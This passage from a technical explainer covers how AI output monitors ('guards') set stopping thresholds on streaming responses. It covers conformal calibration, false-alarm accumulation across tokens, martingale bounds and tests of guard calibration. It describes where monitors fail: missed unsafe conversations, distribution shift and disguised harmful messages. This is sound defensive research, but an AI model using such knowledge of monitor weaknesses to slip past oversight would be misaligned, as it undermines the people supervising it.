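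The argument requires the new harmless items to be exchangeable with the calibration items, meaning that they come from the same source and could have appeared in any order among them. The developer must also fix the guard before calculating the ranks. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration items, the true false-alarm rate of a particular threshold will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

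*ConformalGuard* tested the method on phishing and spam emails rather than on guard models. It used 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target of 1%.

| Classifier | False alarms, tuned threshold | False alarms, conformal | Harmful emails caught, tuned | Harmful emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
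| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two prompted models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, which left few possible thresholds. For GPT-4o, the nearest threshold that met the 1% limit missed almost half of the harmful emails. Sampling GPT-4o's score at random instead, and averaging three samples, gave a finer scale and caught 73.2% of harmful emails, compared with 28.5% for a single sample.

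The tuned threshold's 4.0% for Claude is surprisingly high. The tuning set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone would rarely move a 1% rate by more than half a percentage point. The tuning procedure may have handled tied scores badly. If so, choosing the next higher score would have worked as well as the conformal method. The two methods gave similar results for BERT, which had over 1,000 different scores.

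The guarantee on false alarms weakens when the traffic changes. When BERT was calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on another, its false-alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. An attacker who disguises harmful messages doesn't break the guarantee, because it limits only false alarms and not the number of harmful messages missed.

*CORA* (2026) applies a similar method to AI agents that operate a phone, but uses it to limit harm. It chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps the expected share of actions that are both harmful and executed below a limit such as 1%. This is a share of all actions, not just harmful ones. If only 0.5% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, the agent could execute all the harmful ones and still meet the 1% limit.

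### Checking the same response hundreds of times

Each check of a streaming response adds another chance of stopping it wrongly. Suppose a guard has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check. If it checks every token of a 500-token response, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. If it checks once per sentence, for 20 checks in total, the chance is 2%. In practice, scores at neighbouring tokens are usually similar, so false alarms cluster and affect fewer responses, but the false-alarm rate per token is still a poor guide to the rate per response.

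One remedy is to stop only after two alarms in a row, a rule that Kavumba and colleagues take from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce the rate of wrong stops from 39% to about 0.05%. But if half of all false alarms last for at least two tokens, the rule prevents only half of the wrong stops. It also delays every correct stop by one token.

Setting the threshold on whole responses is more reliable. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts any alarm during a safe response as one false alarm, however many checks there are. For example, an operator can run the guard over 999 complete, harmless responses and record the highest risk score in each. If the threshold is the tenth highest of those scores, and only a score above it triggers a stop, then on average at most 1% of new harmless responses will be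 stopped. The number of tokens and the similarity between neighbouring scores don't affect this limit, because the 999 responses have the same features as the new ones.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard on conversations in which people tried to make an assistant misbehave, checking after each turn. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations, even when the limit was lenient. On another dataset, FineHarm, a small model trained to detect harm at each token caught nearly all of the unsafe responses. The method limits false alarms, but the share of unsafe content caught depends on the quality of the guard.

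A more complex sequential test learns how scores are distributed at each step. Compared with the single threshold, it caught more on the first dataset and less on the second, and it raised its alarms later on both. However, if scores tend to rise with length even in harmless responses, a single threshold high enough for the end of a response will be too high for the beginning.

### How far a true risk can wander

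Repeated checks are much less of a problem if the score is the true continuation risk. That risk at any token equals the average of its possible values one token later. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and the property limits how often it can reach a high value by chance.

Suppose a response starts with a risk of 0.02, and the operator stops it if the risk ever reaches 0.5. Let q be the probability that this happens. The average risk at the end, counting stopped responses at the risk they had when stopped, must still be 0.02. The stopped responses contribute at least 0.5q to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. So 0.5q ≤ 0.02, and q is at most 0.04, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. In general, by Ville's inequality, a risk that starts at r reaches a threshold t with probability at most r/t.

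Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, derive a related limit for safe responses only. Restated in terms of risk, the limit is that if all prompts start at risk r, the share of safe responses that ever reach risk t is at most [(1 − t)/t] × [r/(1 − r)]. The table gives both limits for a starting risk of 0.02.

| Threshold | Responses that reach it, at most | Safe responses that reach it, at most |
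|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 42% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 0.2% |

In the first row, using the cost-based threshold at every token could stop up to 41% of safe responses, even with perfect forecasts. The formula F/(F + L) is for a single choice between stopping the response now and letting all of it through, but on a stream the operator can usually still stop at the next token.

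Suppose the risk that a response is harmful is now 0.05, and the next token will either raise it to 0.5 (with probability 0.1) or lower it to 0. Let F be the loss from stopping a harmless response and L the loss from letting a harmful one through, with L = 20F. The expected loss is 0.95F if the operator stops now and F if the whole response goes through. If the operator waits for one token and stops only if the risk rises to 0.5, the expected loss is 0.05F, provided that the token itself does no harm. The threshold based on L and F is therefore right for the last moment at which the operator can still prevent the harm, and too low before then.

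Waiting is safest if the user can't see the latest text yet. With *SentGuard*, the assistant writes the next sentence while the guard checks the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Without such a delay, the user can receive harmful text while the guard waits. In an example from *ADTGuard*, a response ridicules someone through a list of ten euphemistic suggestions. The risk score first exceeds 0.5 at token 105 of 236, after the user has received four of the suggestions.

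### Testing a guard over the whole response

The martingale limits hold for the true risk, which a guard only estimates. Einbinder and colleagues warn that a learned estimate may not be a martingale. Good calibration at each length doesn't guarantee that it is one.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses will end up unsafe. At every checkpoint, a guard gives a score of 0.5 to those 20 and to 20 of the 980 safe responses, and 0 to the rest. Half of the responses scored 0.5 are unsafe and none of the others are, so the ECE is 0 at every checkpoint. But if a different 20 safe responses score 0.5 each time, every safe response will have scored 0.5 once after 49 checkpoints. An operator who stops responses at 0.5 would then stop all 1,000. If the scores were each response's true risk, starting at 0.02, at most 40 would be expected to reach 0.5.

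The average score in this example is 0.02 at every checkpoint, so checking that the average stays level wouldn't reveal the problem. An operator needs to follow individual responses, using fresh ones that the deployed assistant has finished without interruption, and can run three further tests:

- **Next score.** Group responses by their present score and compare it with their average score at the next checkpoint. The two should match. In the example, responses at 0.5 average only 0.25 at the next checkpoint.
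- **Crossings.** Count how many responses ever reach the threshold. If they start at about 0.02, no more than about 4% should reach 0.5. In the example, all of them do.
- **Outcomes at the first crossing.** Find the share of responses that end up unsafe among those that reach the threshold. It should be at least as high as the threshold itself, but in the example it is 2% instead of 50%.

The last test matters most for a guard that stops responses, because it measures calibration when the operator acts. It needs a lot of data. If 40 of 1,000 responses reach the threshold and about half of those are unsafe, the standard error of that share is 8 percentage points. A guard whose score never changes can also pass all three tests. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a guard that always gives 0.02 has the right average at every step and never reaches the threshold. The operator must therefore also check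 that scores near the end of a response separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

If a guard fails, the operator can limit wrong stops by setting the threshold on whole responses, as Schirmer and colleagues do. Einbinder and colleagues use the same kind of correction for their own system, which removes candidate tokens whose predicted safety is too low and lets the assistant choose among the others. A false alarm therefore changes the wording of a harmless answer instead of cutting it off.
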